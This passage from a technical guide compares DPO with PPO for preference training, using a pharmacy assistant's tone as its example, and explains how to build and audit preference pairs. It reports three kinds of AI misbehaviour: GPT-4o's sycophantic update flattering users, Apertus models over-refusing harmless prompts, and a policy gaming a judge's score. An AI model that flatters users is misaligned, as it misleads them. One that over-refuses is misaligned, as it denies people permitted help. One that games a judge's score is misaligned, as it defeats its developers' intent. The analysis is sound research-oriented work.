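In their original tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed as well as PPO or better. In the test closest to tone, they trained GPT-2-large, a small model, to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the preference labels, so the researchers knew the true reward. They did 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and measured each policy's reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward for any given divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that received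 the classifier's score directly.

GPT-4 compared summaries of Reddit posts by a larger model, GPT-J, with summaries that people had written. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57% at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely token. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO 26%.

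In a direct comparison of the two models, people preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. When GPT-4 was the judge, a small change in its instructions reversed the result. It preferred DPO's summary 54% of the time when the question mentioned conciseness, but only 47% of the time when it was asked only which summary better covered the important points.

The dialogue test is the closest to the pharmacy's task but the weakest comparison, because it included no working PPO model. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They also tried a publicly available PPO model, but could find no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model. As a stand-in for PPO, they used a reward model to choose the best of 128 replies. DPO did about as well or better, which is a good result.

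Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that PPO had lost comparisons with DPO because it was poorly tuned. They first tested this on programming problems with a 34-billion-parameter model. After SFT, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. A basic PPO run with small batches reduced this to 18.0%. Larger batches, a reference model that slowly followed the policy, and a rescaling of PPO's training signal raised it to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same changes raised the average score only from 0.706 to 0.718. A poorly tuned PPO run can therefore make a model worse, although the risk seems smaller for conversation than for code.

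Tuning PPO properly changed the result. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's conversations with both methods and used GPT-4 to compare the replies. GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

They also trained the model on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and safety separately. To merge the two labels, they chose the more helpful reply if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. A pharmacy might well adopt the same rule. Automatic scorers rated the results. The table shows helpfulness relative to a model released by the dataset's creators.

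| Training | Safe replies | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on the dataset's safe replies | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe replies | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe replies | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on fresh samples | 99.9% | −2.96 |
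| PPO from the general SFT model | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Most of DPO's safety deficit came from the data and the starting model. SFT on replies like those in the triples added 16 points to the safety rate, and removing pairs in which both replies were unsafe added another 9. Removing pairs in which both replies were *safe* raised the rate again but made the model much less helpful. In those pairs, as in the pharmacy's comparison of the careful ibuprofen reply with the disclaimer, the preferred reply is the more helpful one.

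No version of DPO in the table equalled PPO on both measures. However, the scorers came from the dataset's creators, and a policy trained on a reward model that learned from the same comparisons may score higher with them than it would with people. On hard programming contests, DPO produced meaningless fragments and solved nothing, while PPO solved 22.4%. This failure is weak evidence about tone, because many different replies to a customer are acceptable, whereas a program has to pass every test.

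### When the two routes coincide, and why fresh samples help

In theory, DPO and RLHF reach the same policy if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons cover the replies that matter, both networks are flexible enough to represent the solution, and both training runs reach their optimum. The one-parameter example showed what happens when the policy isn't flexible enough, but poor coverage causes a different problem.

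Xu, Fu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach, using a reward model fitted to the triples, also minimises the DPO loss on those triples. The reverse is false, because the DPO loss has further minima that PPO can't reach. They give an example with three replies, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0. The only triple prefers reply A to reply B. If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for A and B, the loss is

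$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$$

The loss is lowest whenever $b$ is 0 and $a$ is not. A policy that always gives reply A reaches this minimum, but so does one that gives reply A 10% of the time and reply C, which is in none of the triples, 90% of the time. PPO can't arrive at the second policy, because its best policy multiplies each reference probability by some factor, and the reference probability of reply C is 0.

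The example is artificial because a real language model never gives a reply a probability of exactly 0, but the same researchers found a milder form of the problem when they trained small networks on eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored responses outside its training data too highly, but PPO was less affected because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, which kept the probability of these responses down. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the replies in its triples. If the pharmacy's triples all set the careful reply against the disclaimer, the loss doesn't directly limit the probability of the breezy reply.

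Fresh samples address this by putting the assistant's current habits into the data. Suppose that, after some training, the pharmacy's assistant stops writing disclaimers and starts opening every answer with two sentences of sympathy. A dataset collected before the run contains no such replies, so the habit can grow unnoticed. If the assistant writes new replies during training and somebody compares them, the overly sympathetic ones will lose some comparisons. With fresh samples, nobody has to judge replies that the assistant no longer writes.

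Sampling new replies and comparing them with a reward model helps even though the reward model was trained only on the original triples and sampling adds no human judgement. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) attributes the benefit to the fact that, on many tasks, it is easier to learn to recognise a good answer than to produce one. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning searches only for policies that do well by that rule. The advantage should shrink where judging is no simpler than writing. A greeting in the house style may be such a case, as anyone who can recognise one can probably write it. Checking that a reply includes the right warning for a particular medicine seems easier than writing a reply that does.

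*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) separates the effect of fresh samples from the effect of the loss. It compares DPO with GRPO on mathematics and open-ended instructions, varying how recent the samples are. With fresh or fairly fresh samples, the two methods performed about equally well, and both did much better than training on a fixed dataset. This suggests that much of the benefit people attribute to reinforcement learning comes from fresh samples, which DPO can use too.

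### Online DPO and Apertus 1.5

In *online DPO*, the current policy writes several replies to each prompt and a judge scores them. The highest-scoring reply becomes the chosen reply in a new preference triple, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected reply. The software updates the policy with the ordinary DPO loss, then moves on to the next batch of prompts. This cycle of sampling and scoring comes from RLHF and brings back much of the computation that DPO had removed.

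*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, presents DOTA, a method for reducing the computation used in online training. Earlier methods generated replies to every question and then kept the pairs with the widest gap in score, which saved training time but not the time spent generating replies. A wide gap is also a poor guide to which pairs are useful, since the model may already have learned that preference. DOTA estimates how strongly a pair would change the current model and uses these estimates to pick promising questions before the model answers them. On three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut computation to a third without making training less effective.

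Apertus 1.5 is a large recent example of online DPO. It is a pair of open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from a project led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes the whole pipeline. Each model went through SFT, then reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics, and then preference training.

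The smaller model received only online DPO. It generated 12 replies to each of 242,688 prompts, about 2.9 million replies, and another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored them for helpfulness. The run took less than 12 hours on 24 computing nodes, eight of which were used only for scoring.

When the team tried the same thing on the larger model, its replies became short and brittle. Reinforcement learning had already cut its average chat reply from 367 tokens to 253. The team therefore added a round of ordinary DPO beforehand, on a fixed set of about 246,000 pairs, and the average length rose to 495. The replies in this set came from 24 models of very different sizes, and a judge had picked the best and worst for each prompt. A plausible reason for the improvement is that online DPO can only choose among replies that the policy already writes. If all eight samples are curt, the best of them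 is still curt. A fixed dataset can contain replies that the model would never have produced. A pharmacy whose assistant has never sounded warm would have the same problem and would need to start with some warm replies from other writers.

The table shows some of the scores before and after preference training. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge chat replies, and the charter test measures how well replies follow the project's published principles.

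| | 8B before | 8B after DPO | 8B after charter stage | 70B before | 70B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| Charter | 34.3 | 56.8 | 66.7 | 50.9 | 72.2 |
| MATH | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| Average of 37 tests | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.3 | 61.2 |

The models' safety posture also changed considerably, which these averages don't show. Xu, Turki and colleagues measured refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The 8B model refused 3.6% of them after SFT and 81.5% at the end, while the 70B model went from 2.9% to 67.6%. Most of the rise came during DPO, although reinforcement learning had already taken the 70B model to 24.7%. The team warns that some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so the trend matters more than the exact level. Having the judge in the online stage score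 only helpfulness did not prevent over-refusal, although one might have expected it to discourage refusals. Perhaps the judge rated refusals as the most helpful replies to alarming prompts, or perhaps the models learned to refuse from the safety prompts in the mixture and applied the lesson too widely.

The charter stage uses written advice instead of pairs or scores. The 8B model writes a reply, and a judge reads it alongside the charter and writes advice on how to improve it. The software then adds this advice to the prompt and has the same model recompute the probability of each token in its original reply. Tokens that conflict with the advice become less likely. The model then trains to match these new probabilities without seeing the advice, a procedure called self-distillation.

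For the pharmacy's disclaimer, the advice might be "state the known risk before referring the customer". Given this advice, the model would assign a lower probability to the opening "I am an AI assistant", while the probability of "please consult" might hardly change. The method therefore identifies which words were at fault, which a label on a whole reply can't do. Training was also short, taking 117 steps and two hours. The 8B model gained ten points on both the charter test and AlpacaEval and lost three on MATH. The team left this stage out of the released 70B model because it had made the model worse at mathematics. They later traced that damage to an inconsistent tokeniser setting, and after they corrected it, the stage added only 2.4 points on the charter test.

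### Scoring tone with a rubric

A rubric makes tone easier to score by replacing one vague question with several narrower ones, which a language model can answer for thousands of replies. For the fixed Apertus dataset, the judge rated each reply from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge gave 60% to a four and 40% to a five, the reply scored 4.4. This produces fewer ties than whole numbers would.

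As with triples, scores for different prompts don't have to be comparable. Online DPO and GRPO compare replies to the same prompt, so the judge can score replies about ibuprofen more strictly than replies about sun cream without harming training.

Whether warmth can make up for a missing warning depends on how the pharmacy combines the marks. Suppose it marks warmth, clarity and safety from 0 to 1 and adds them up. The breezy ibuprofen reply gets 1, 1 and 0, a total of 2. The disclaimer gets 0.2, 0.5 and 1, a total of 1.7, so the breezy reply beats it despite being dangerous. If the pharmacy instead adds warmth and clarity and multiplies the sum by safety, the breezy reply scores 0 and the disclaimer 0.7. The careful reply, with 0.8, 0.9 and 1, wins under either rule. Multiplication works here because the pharmacy requires safety but can accept varying degrees of warmth.

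Adding criteria to a rubric doesn't always add information. The four Apertus scores were highly correlated, so the team kept only helpfulness for the online stage. The policy may also learn to raise the judge's score rather than satisfy the customer. If the judge counts exclamation marks as warmth, the sample with the most of them will keep winning. Training on triples labelled by pharmacists leaves no judge to exploit, but the triples can contain the same bias if the pharmacists preferred excited replies.

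### Two reward-based cases at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the fault to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since users sometimes favour agreement. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

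DPO would probably not have avoided this. If OpenAI had turned the ratings into triples, the agreeable reply would often have been the chosen one, and DPO would have made it more likely. The theorem by Xu, Fu and colleagues supports this, since any flattering policy that PPO finds through a reward model fitted to biased comparisons also minimises the DPO loss on those comparisons. A large batch of such triples would also have diluted the older ones, much as the new signal diluted the old reward.

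A developer has to check for the fault deliberately on either route, but the routes differ in how the developer might notice and repair it. With triples, someone can read a sample of the chosen replies and see that they flatter. With separate reward signals, a developer can score a flattering reply and a frank one, find that the flattering one scores higher, and reduce the weight of the ratings.

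OpenAI developed safe-completion training to fix a different fault. Its earlier models were trained to decide whether a request was harmful, then either comply fully or refuse. This works badly for questions with both innocent and dangerous uses. A customer who asks how much paracetamol is too much may be a worried parent or someone planning self-harm, and the wording may not show which. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward based on the reply rather than the request. It multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, much like the pharmacy's second rule. A refusal can still score well if it explains why and offers a safe alternative, and a partial answer can score higher than a bare refusal.

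Here too the fault lay in what the developers asked for. DPO on triples in which one reply complies fully and the other refuses would have taught the same all-or-nothing choice. But triples can also express the better policy. For the paracetamol question, the chosen reply could give the limit on the packet, explain that an overdose needs urgent treatment even if the person feels well, and say where to get help at once. The rejected reply could be a bare refusal in one triple and a reply that discusses lethal amounts in another. DPO can't easily copy the graded score, though. A reward can penalise a reply with one risky detail less than a reply with five, whereas a triple only records which of two replies is better.

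### The pharmacy's decision

For a small organisation with a clear idea of how its assistant should sound, DPO on its own triples is a reasonable place to start because it is cheap and the staff can read every training example. The published comparisons favour PPO or training on fresh samples when developers have the skill and computing power, but they mostly measure general helpfulness, safety and code, and none tests whether an assistant keeps to a house style.

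The case for a scorer is stronger when the rules keep changing, provided the scorer is a judge that reads a written rubric. If the pharmacy decided that customers on blood pressure tablets should avoid ibuprofen altogether, every chosen reply that says "ask first" would need rewriting. An ordinary reward model would also be out of date, because it learned from the same labels. The judge would need only a new line in its rubric, and the pharmacy could then generate new triples and train again. Facts that change every week, such as opening hours, belong in the assistant's standing instructions instead.

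| Aim | Start with | Add a judge or reward model when | Watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | SFT on good replies, then DPO on the pharmacy's own triples | The assistant develops habits that no triple covers, and staff can't label fresh samples fast enough | A judge that mistakes exclamation marks for warmth |
| Refusals | DPO on triples that reject needless refusals as well as unsafe answers | The right answer is often partial, and some mistakes are much worse than others | A rise in refusals of harmless requests while average scores improve |
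| Changing requirements | A written rubric and a judge, with online DPO or repeated rounds of new triples | From the outset, if the rules change often; otherwise staff can relabel the triples and rerun DPO | Old triples or an old reward model that still favour the previous rule |

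## Writing and checking the triples

With DPO, most of the pharmacy's work goes into the data. Its staff write a short specification of the behaviour they want, collect prompts that elicit it, produce two replies to each prompt, label them, audit the set for unintended patterns and set some prompts aside for testing.

### Specification and prompts

The specification can fit on one page, provided that two people could check a reply against each line and agree on whether it complies. A line such as "use the customer's own word for the medicine" meets this requirement, but "be warm" is too vague. A second list, which the audit will need, should cover what must not change, such as the facts, the referral to the pharmacist and the usual length.

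A description of the preferred reply doesn't by itself show what to change in a draft. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants concise troubleshooting advice. One draft buries the solution in background and needs cutting, while another leaves out an essential step and needs it added. The pharmacy could therefore attach two or three edited replies to each line of its specification, with the changes marked.

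The obvious source of prompts is the pharmacy's own customer messages, with names and other identifying details removed. The prompts should include situations that call for a change of tone, such as a child who has swallowed some tablets, and plenty of ordinary ones that don't. Staff can test a prompt by having the untuned assistant answer it several times. If every reply already meets the specification, the assistant will learn little from that prompt.

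For its Good Vibes Corp example, OpenAI started with ten customer questions and had a model write 49 related ones for each, making 500 in total. This is quick, but the questions cover only about ten situations.

More prompts on a subject don't necessarily make a model better at it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes an experiment in which adding programming prompts to the preference data lowered scores on programming tests. The developers say this happened because the subject of a prompt doesn't always match the contrast between its two replies. A thousand questions about medicines will do little to improve the pharmacy assistant's answers about them if the two replies to each question differ only in their greetings.

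### Four sources of replies

Editing produces the cleanest pairs. The untuned assistant answers, and a pharmacist changes only what breaks the specification. Her version becomes the chosen reply and the original the rejected one. Text she leaves unchanged appears in both, so it adds little to the gradient. She can also make a rejected reply by deleting the warning from a good one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, suggest both light human edits and deliberate corruptions as low-effort ways to make pairs, but leave them for future work. At five minutes an edit, 500 pairs would take about 42 hours.

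Prompting a model to write the responses is cheaper. OpenAI had the same model write both the preferred and rejected responses, once as an "outrageously friendly" agent and once as a terse one without empathy. The saved records contain only a neutral line about customer support in place of these instructions, so the tuned model learns to be friendly without being told to.

Such extreme instructions change too much at once. In the sample pair, the friendly reply has 48 words and four emojis, while the blunt reply has seven words. The friendly reply also lets the customer give an email address instead of an order number. The code stops every reply at 80 tokens, and a friendly reply is more likely to reach that limit and end mid-sentence. DPO would then reinforce ending mid-sentence. A better instruction for the pharmacy would be "rewrite this reply in the house voice, change no facts and stay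 within ten words of its length".

A stronger model can write the chosen replies, but its habits will show up in them. The *Olmo 3* developers removed chosen replies that mentioned other companies' models. A model can also revise its own drafts against written principles, a method used for voice as well as safety.

The untuned assistant is a natural source of rejected replies, because training should discourage the faults that it really has. Taking its replies at random is less useful. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) includes a theorem about fixed chosen replies paired with rejected replies sampled from the model in training. With such data, DPO comes close to ordinary SFT on the chosen replies. The reason is easy to see at the start of training. Each rejected sample lowers its own probability, but all the probabilities must sum to one, so the average push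 over the model's own samples is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Every triple starts with the same weight, so the pushes away from unfiltered rejected samples cancel on average, leaving only the pull towards the chosen reply. If the staff select rejected samples with a particular fault, such as disclaimers, the pushes no longer cancel.

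The fourth source is the best and worst of several samples. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it in *DRIFTLENS* to stop irrelevant facts about a user, such as age or occupation, from changing a model's reasoning. They generated ten replies to each question, and a judge scored them for helpfulness and checked whether the irrelevant fact had distracted the model. A chosen reply needed the top helpfulness score, no distraction and an acknowledgement that the fact was irrelevant. A rejected reply had a lower helpfulness score and failed at least one of the other checks. Another model then rewrote both replies in the same format to reduce accidental differences in style. The pharmacy can't copy that step when it trains tone, because the rewriting model would give both replies its own tone.

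| Source | Advantage | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Human edits of the assistant's replies | Small, deliberate differences | Slow, and one editor's habits may spread |
| A specially prompted or stronger model | Cheap, and can write in a tone the assistant lacks | Changes in length, content and formatting along with tone |
| The untuned assistant, for the rejected side | Shows faults the assistant really has | Random samples add little to SFT |
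| Best and worst of several samples | Both replies come from similar writers | Copies the judge's tastes, and the best sample may still be poor |

### Why the difference matters more than the quality

Geng and colleagues propose that a model can learn from the difference between two replies even when neither is better than what it already writes. They call the difference a delta and the effect *delta learning*. In their simplest test, which was about style, they trained a small Llama model on replies with two or three bold section headings. Before this training, the model used 5.9 per reply.

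| Training | Headings per reply afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on replies with three | 4.4 |
| DPO preferring three to two | 81.1 |
| DPO preferring two to three | 1.1 |
| DPO with three on both sides | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in its examples, while DPO trained it to favour more headings, and it learned to turn nearly every word into one. A pharmacy's model could overuse exclamation marks in the same way if the chosen replies have one and the rejected replies have none, because those pairs don't show that several are worse than one. Adding pairs in which a reply with one exclamation mark is chosen over a reply with four should help.

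Geng and colleagues then tested the idea at full scale on a model with 8 billion parameters. The original preference data for Tülu 3, an open model, came from the replies of much larger models, which GPT-4o graded at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write every chosen reply and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write every rejected one, so no grading was needed. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original data, although the model that wrote the chosen replies scored only 57.5.

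A wider gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies helped up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the benefit levelled off. Two datasets, in which the largest Qwen model wrote the chosen replies and another large one wrote the rejected replies, made the model worse. The probabilities of both replies fell during training, and the researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid replies better than its own.

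*Olmo 3* reports the same problem. Its developers took an older method, in which a judge ranks replies from several models, and updated it with a better judge and newer models, but the results did not improve. The paper's explanation is that the new models were all so good that the chosen and rejected replies hardly differed. The table shows average scores for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Preference data | Average score |
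|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 |
| Older dataset | 55.5 |
| Updated judge and models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst reply always rejected | 57.4 |
| Large model over small model, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair together | 60.4 |

One model may write better replies than another on average, but the gap varies from pair to pair. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish a *generator-level* delta, the difference in ability between the models that write the replies, from a *sample-level* delta, the difference in quality within one pair. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. Using a stronger model to write the chosen replies barely changed its mathematics scores but improved its results in science and programming. Training on 5,000 pairs, selected by a judge for the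 widest gaps in reasoning quality, worked as well as training on all 16,500, or better. If this carries over to tone, a few hundred pairs with an obvious difference could help the pharmacy more than a thousand with a slight one.

Pan and colleagues conclude instead that the quality of the chosen reply matters most. In one set of datasets, they kept the best available reply as the chosen one and made the rejected reply progressively worse. In the other, they kept a poor rejected reply and made the chosen one progressively better. Both changes widen the quality gap between the replies, but improving the chosen reply mattered more than worsening the rejected one.

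This conflicts less with delta learning than it seems to. Geng and colleagues also found that chosen replies from a much weaker model gave smaller gains, and that extra quality stopped helping once the chosen replies were about as good as the model's own. The pharmacy's chosen replies should therefore be at least as good as its assistant's usual ones. Once they are, the staff should focus on the contrast between chosen and rejected replies. They should still make sure the facts are right, because a false statement in a chosen reply is dangerous however good the contrast is.

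### When one pair of writers gives the answer away

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much worse results from pairs made by two models than from an existing dataset in which a judge had ranked replies from many models. To make the pairs, they reused the dataset's prompts and regenerated the replies with one large and one small model. The original data raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model by 4.8 percentage points, while the two-model data lowered it by 0.14 points on average across several pairs of models. Other models of up to 8 billion parameters also did better when trained on the original data.

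Going by the training logs, the reverse seemed true. On the two-model data, the trained models ordered about 27% more of the pairs correctly, with wider margins. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to recognise which model wrote each response. For example, if the large model always uses bullet points and the small one never does, a model can match every label by preferring bullet points.

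Using nine writers instead of two, without a judge, improved the average result for three of the four models tested. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points, still well below the gain from the judge-ranked data. The researchers didn't test their explanation by removing the stylistic differences and training again, so it fits the results but isn't proven.

It isn't clear why two writers were enough for Geng and colleagues and for the Olmo developers but not here. The pharmacy should probably be cautious, since all these tests concern knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, where formatting is mostly noise. In tone training, style is what the model should learn, so a writer's accidental habits are harder to separate from the intended change. If one pharmacist writes every chosen reply and the assistant writes every rejected one, her frequent semicolons will predict the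 label as well as her warmth does. Having several people edit the assistant's replies avoids most of this problem.

### Labels, and whose taste they record

When an instruction or a rule decides which reply is chosen, no one has to judge the replies, but the resulting label can be wrong. Geng and colleagues tested their rule that the larger model's reply is better and found that GPT-4o's judgements matched it 80.5% of the time. They also cite an estimate that GPT-4's judgements match those of human annotators only about 65% of the time.

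Labellers should not know who wrote which reply, and the software should shuffle the order of the replies. Labellers should be able to answer "no real difference" or "both are bad", so that the staff can drop or rewrite those pairs. It also helps to ask for a brief reason. DPO can't use the reasons, but the staff may discover from them, for example, that half the rejections were about length.

Two pharmacists can measure their agreement by labelling the same 100 pairs. If they agree on 80 and guessing would give 50, they have achieved 30 of the possible 50 agreements above chance, which is a Cohen's kappa of 0.6. Kappa is worth calculating separately for facts and for tone, because a dispute about whether "Good that you checked first" is kind or patronising may have no right answer. The chief pharmacist can settle a dispute about a warning, and the specification should then record her decision.

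Pooling the labels averages the labellers' tastes, weighted by how many pairs each person labels. If one person labels 600 of 1,000 pairs, the assistant will mostly learn that person's taste. Staff may also have different tastes from the customers who read the replies. Even a representative sample would not produce a compromise, because DPO with a low beta pushes a mild majority preference towards near-certainty.

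Shen and colleagues started from survey answers in which users wanted different things, and built their experiment on two contrasts, warm against impersonal and concise against thorough. Without using DPO, they trained a separate add-on module for each preference, with a router that picks one or two of them according to the request. A small pharmacy can do something simpler and label replies according to the preference expressed in the prompt. The brief reply is the chosen one if a customer writes "just tell me yes or no", and the gentler reply is chosen if she writes that she is worried. Some labels that seem contradictory become consistent once the prompt includes the reason for them.

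### Length and other confounds

A confound is an unintended trait that goes along with the intended one. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, show how small average differences in a preference dataset may change a model. They measured whether traits of a supplied passage, such as its length or its overlap with the question, predicted whether a model would use the passage to answer.

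SFT made the models more inclined to use passages that shared words with the question. DPO reversed this tendency in a small Llama model and strengthened it in a larger one. The researchers trace the difference to the data. In the larger model's dataset, the chosen replies had more of this overlap than the rejected ones (0.192 against 0.161 on a scale from 0 to 1). The gap was narrower in the smaller model's dataset (0.158 against 0.150). Across the traits they studied, the models' preferences after DPO broadly followed the sign of the average difference between chosen and rejected replies. The pattern was weaker on a fact-checking dataset, and the two models differed in size as well as in data. These results don't concern tone, but they are a reason to check averages over the whole dataset, since no single pair would have looked suspicious.

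Length is the best-known confound. Judges tend to prefer longer replies, and larger models tend to write them. Curci and colleagues list *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov, Ermon and Finn, 2024) among earlier attempts to reduce such biases. The problem is still common. When Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen replies and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen reply was longer in 82% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. In the judge-ranked dataset, the chosen reply was longer in 55% of pairs.

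In about a fifth of the unfiltered *Olmo 3* pairs, the chosen reply was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the developers kept only pairs whose replies differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They also made each multi-turn pair identical up to the last turn, so that the label applied only to that turn. The length limit lowered some test scores, especially in mathematics, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter replies when they tried the model themselves. The model trained with the limit also scored better after the reinforcement learning that followed.

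Some losses divide each log-probability by the reply's length, but this doesn't remove other clues to which reply was chosen. Curci and colleagues used such a loss throughout. Two of their Olmo model pairs also showed no tendency towards longer chosen replies, but the results were still poor.

### An audit of 1,000 pairs

Suppose the pharmacy has 1,000 pairs, and the chosen reply is longer in 720 of them. A rule that always picks the longer reply would score 72%. If length were unrelated to the labels, the count would rarely be more than about 30 away from 500. With only 50 pairs, a score of 60% could easily be luck.

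To balance the set, the staff keep the 280 pairs in which the chosen reply is shorter and draw 280 at random from the other 720. The rule then scores 50% on these 560 pairs. This discards 44% of the data and balances only how often the chosen reply is longer, not the size of the difference. If the longer chosen replies are 60 words longer on average and the shorter ones only 5 words shorter, chosen replies still average 27.5 words more than rejected ones. The staff should also match the sizes of the differences, or limit them as the Olmo developers did. They could also keep all 1,000 pairs by rewriting 220 of the 720 so that the rejected reply is longer.

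For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, Curci and colleagues give a formula for the score of the best one-trait rule:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|p_c - p_r\big|$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of chosen replies with the trait and $p_r$ is the share of rejected replies with it. The rule guesses when both replies have the trait or both lack it. If 64% of chosen replies and 20% of rejected ones contain the words "our pharmacist", the rule scores 72%. A high score is a good sign for a trait in the specification, but the score should be close to 50% for a trait on the list of things that must not change.

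An overall score can hide a problem, so the staff should repeat the audit for each kind of question. Suppose a telephone number appears in 90% of chosen replies and 30% of rejected ones for questions about medicines, and the reverse for deliveries. With equal numbers of each, a rule that picks the reply with a telephone number, and guesses when both or neither have one, scores 50% overall. But it scores 80% on medicines, and the opposite rule scores 80% on deliveries. A model can tell the two subjects apart, so it can learn to give a number for medicines and leave it out for deliveries.

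The staff can only check the traits they think of. To look for others, they can count surface features, such as emojis, bullet points, question marks and sentence length, and train a simple classifier to predict from them which reply was chosen. Curci and colleagues did this for mathematics problems with eleven formatting features, excluding length. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation of chosen from rejected replies scores 100%, their classifier scored 83% for one pair of writers and 100% for another. Someone at the pharmacy should then read the pairs that the classifier separates most clearly, because they are likely to show which traits reveal the chosen reply.

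Even this will miss traits that nobody can count. Lee and colleagues sampled right and wrong solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from a single model and built four datasets of pairs, one for each combination of right and wrong as the preferred and rejected answers. The tested model scored about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after training on any of the four, including the one that paired a preferred wrong answer with a rejected right one. The model must have learned something from those pairs that the labels didn't record. A pharmacy that sees an improvement after training can't assume that the trait it meant to teach caused it.

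### Repairing a pair

The pharmacy's first triple has the customer's question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, with this chosen reply:

> It's good that you checked first. Painkillers like ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some blood pressure tablets work less well. Please speak to our pharmacist before you take any, and give them the name of your tablet, because the answer depends on it.

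The rejected reply was a short disclaimer. The pair is a poor example for teaching voice because the replies also differ in length, what they tell the customer and whether they mention being an AI. How to fix the pair depends on which trait the staff want to teach.

| Intended trait | New rejected reply |
|---|---|
| Plain, warm wording | It was prudent to enquire. Analgesics such as ibuprofen can elevate blood pressure, and they can reduce the effectiveness of some antihypertensive medications. Prior to taking any, please consult our pharmacist and provide the name of your medication, because the answer is dependent upon which one you are taking. |
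| Giving general safety information | Good that you checked first. I can't tell you anything here about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, or with any other medicine. Before you take any, please speak to our pharmacist and give them the name of your tablet, because the answer depends on which one you take. |

All three replies have 49 words. The formal one makes the same points in the same order, so the contrast is in the wording. It probably has more tokens, because a word like "antihypertensive" takes several, so the audit should compare token counts across the whole set. The other new reply keeps the house voice and changes only the middle sentence, so the contrast is between giving the facts and withholding them.

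Few pairs will be this neat, and they don't all need to be. If warm replies are a little longer in some pairs and a little shorter in others, length will not predict the label. Several hundred triples with small, varied imperfections are safer than the same number that all share one imperfection.

### Setting test prompts aside

The staff should split the data into training and test sets by situation, not by triple. The two original ibuprofen triples, for example, belong in the same set. Close paraphrases also belong together, because otherwise the test will measure how well the assistant remembers its training. The *Olmo 3* developers looked for such overlaps by comparing runs of eight words or word pieces, and removed training material that shared at least half of these runs with a test item.

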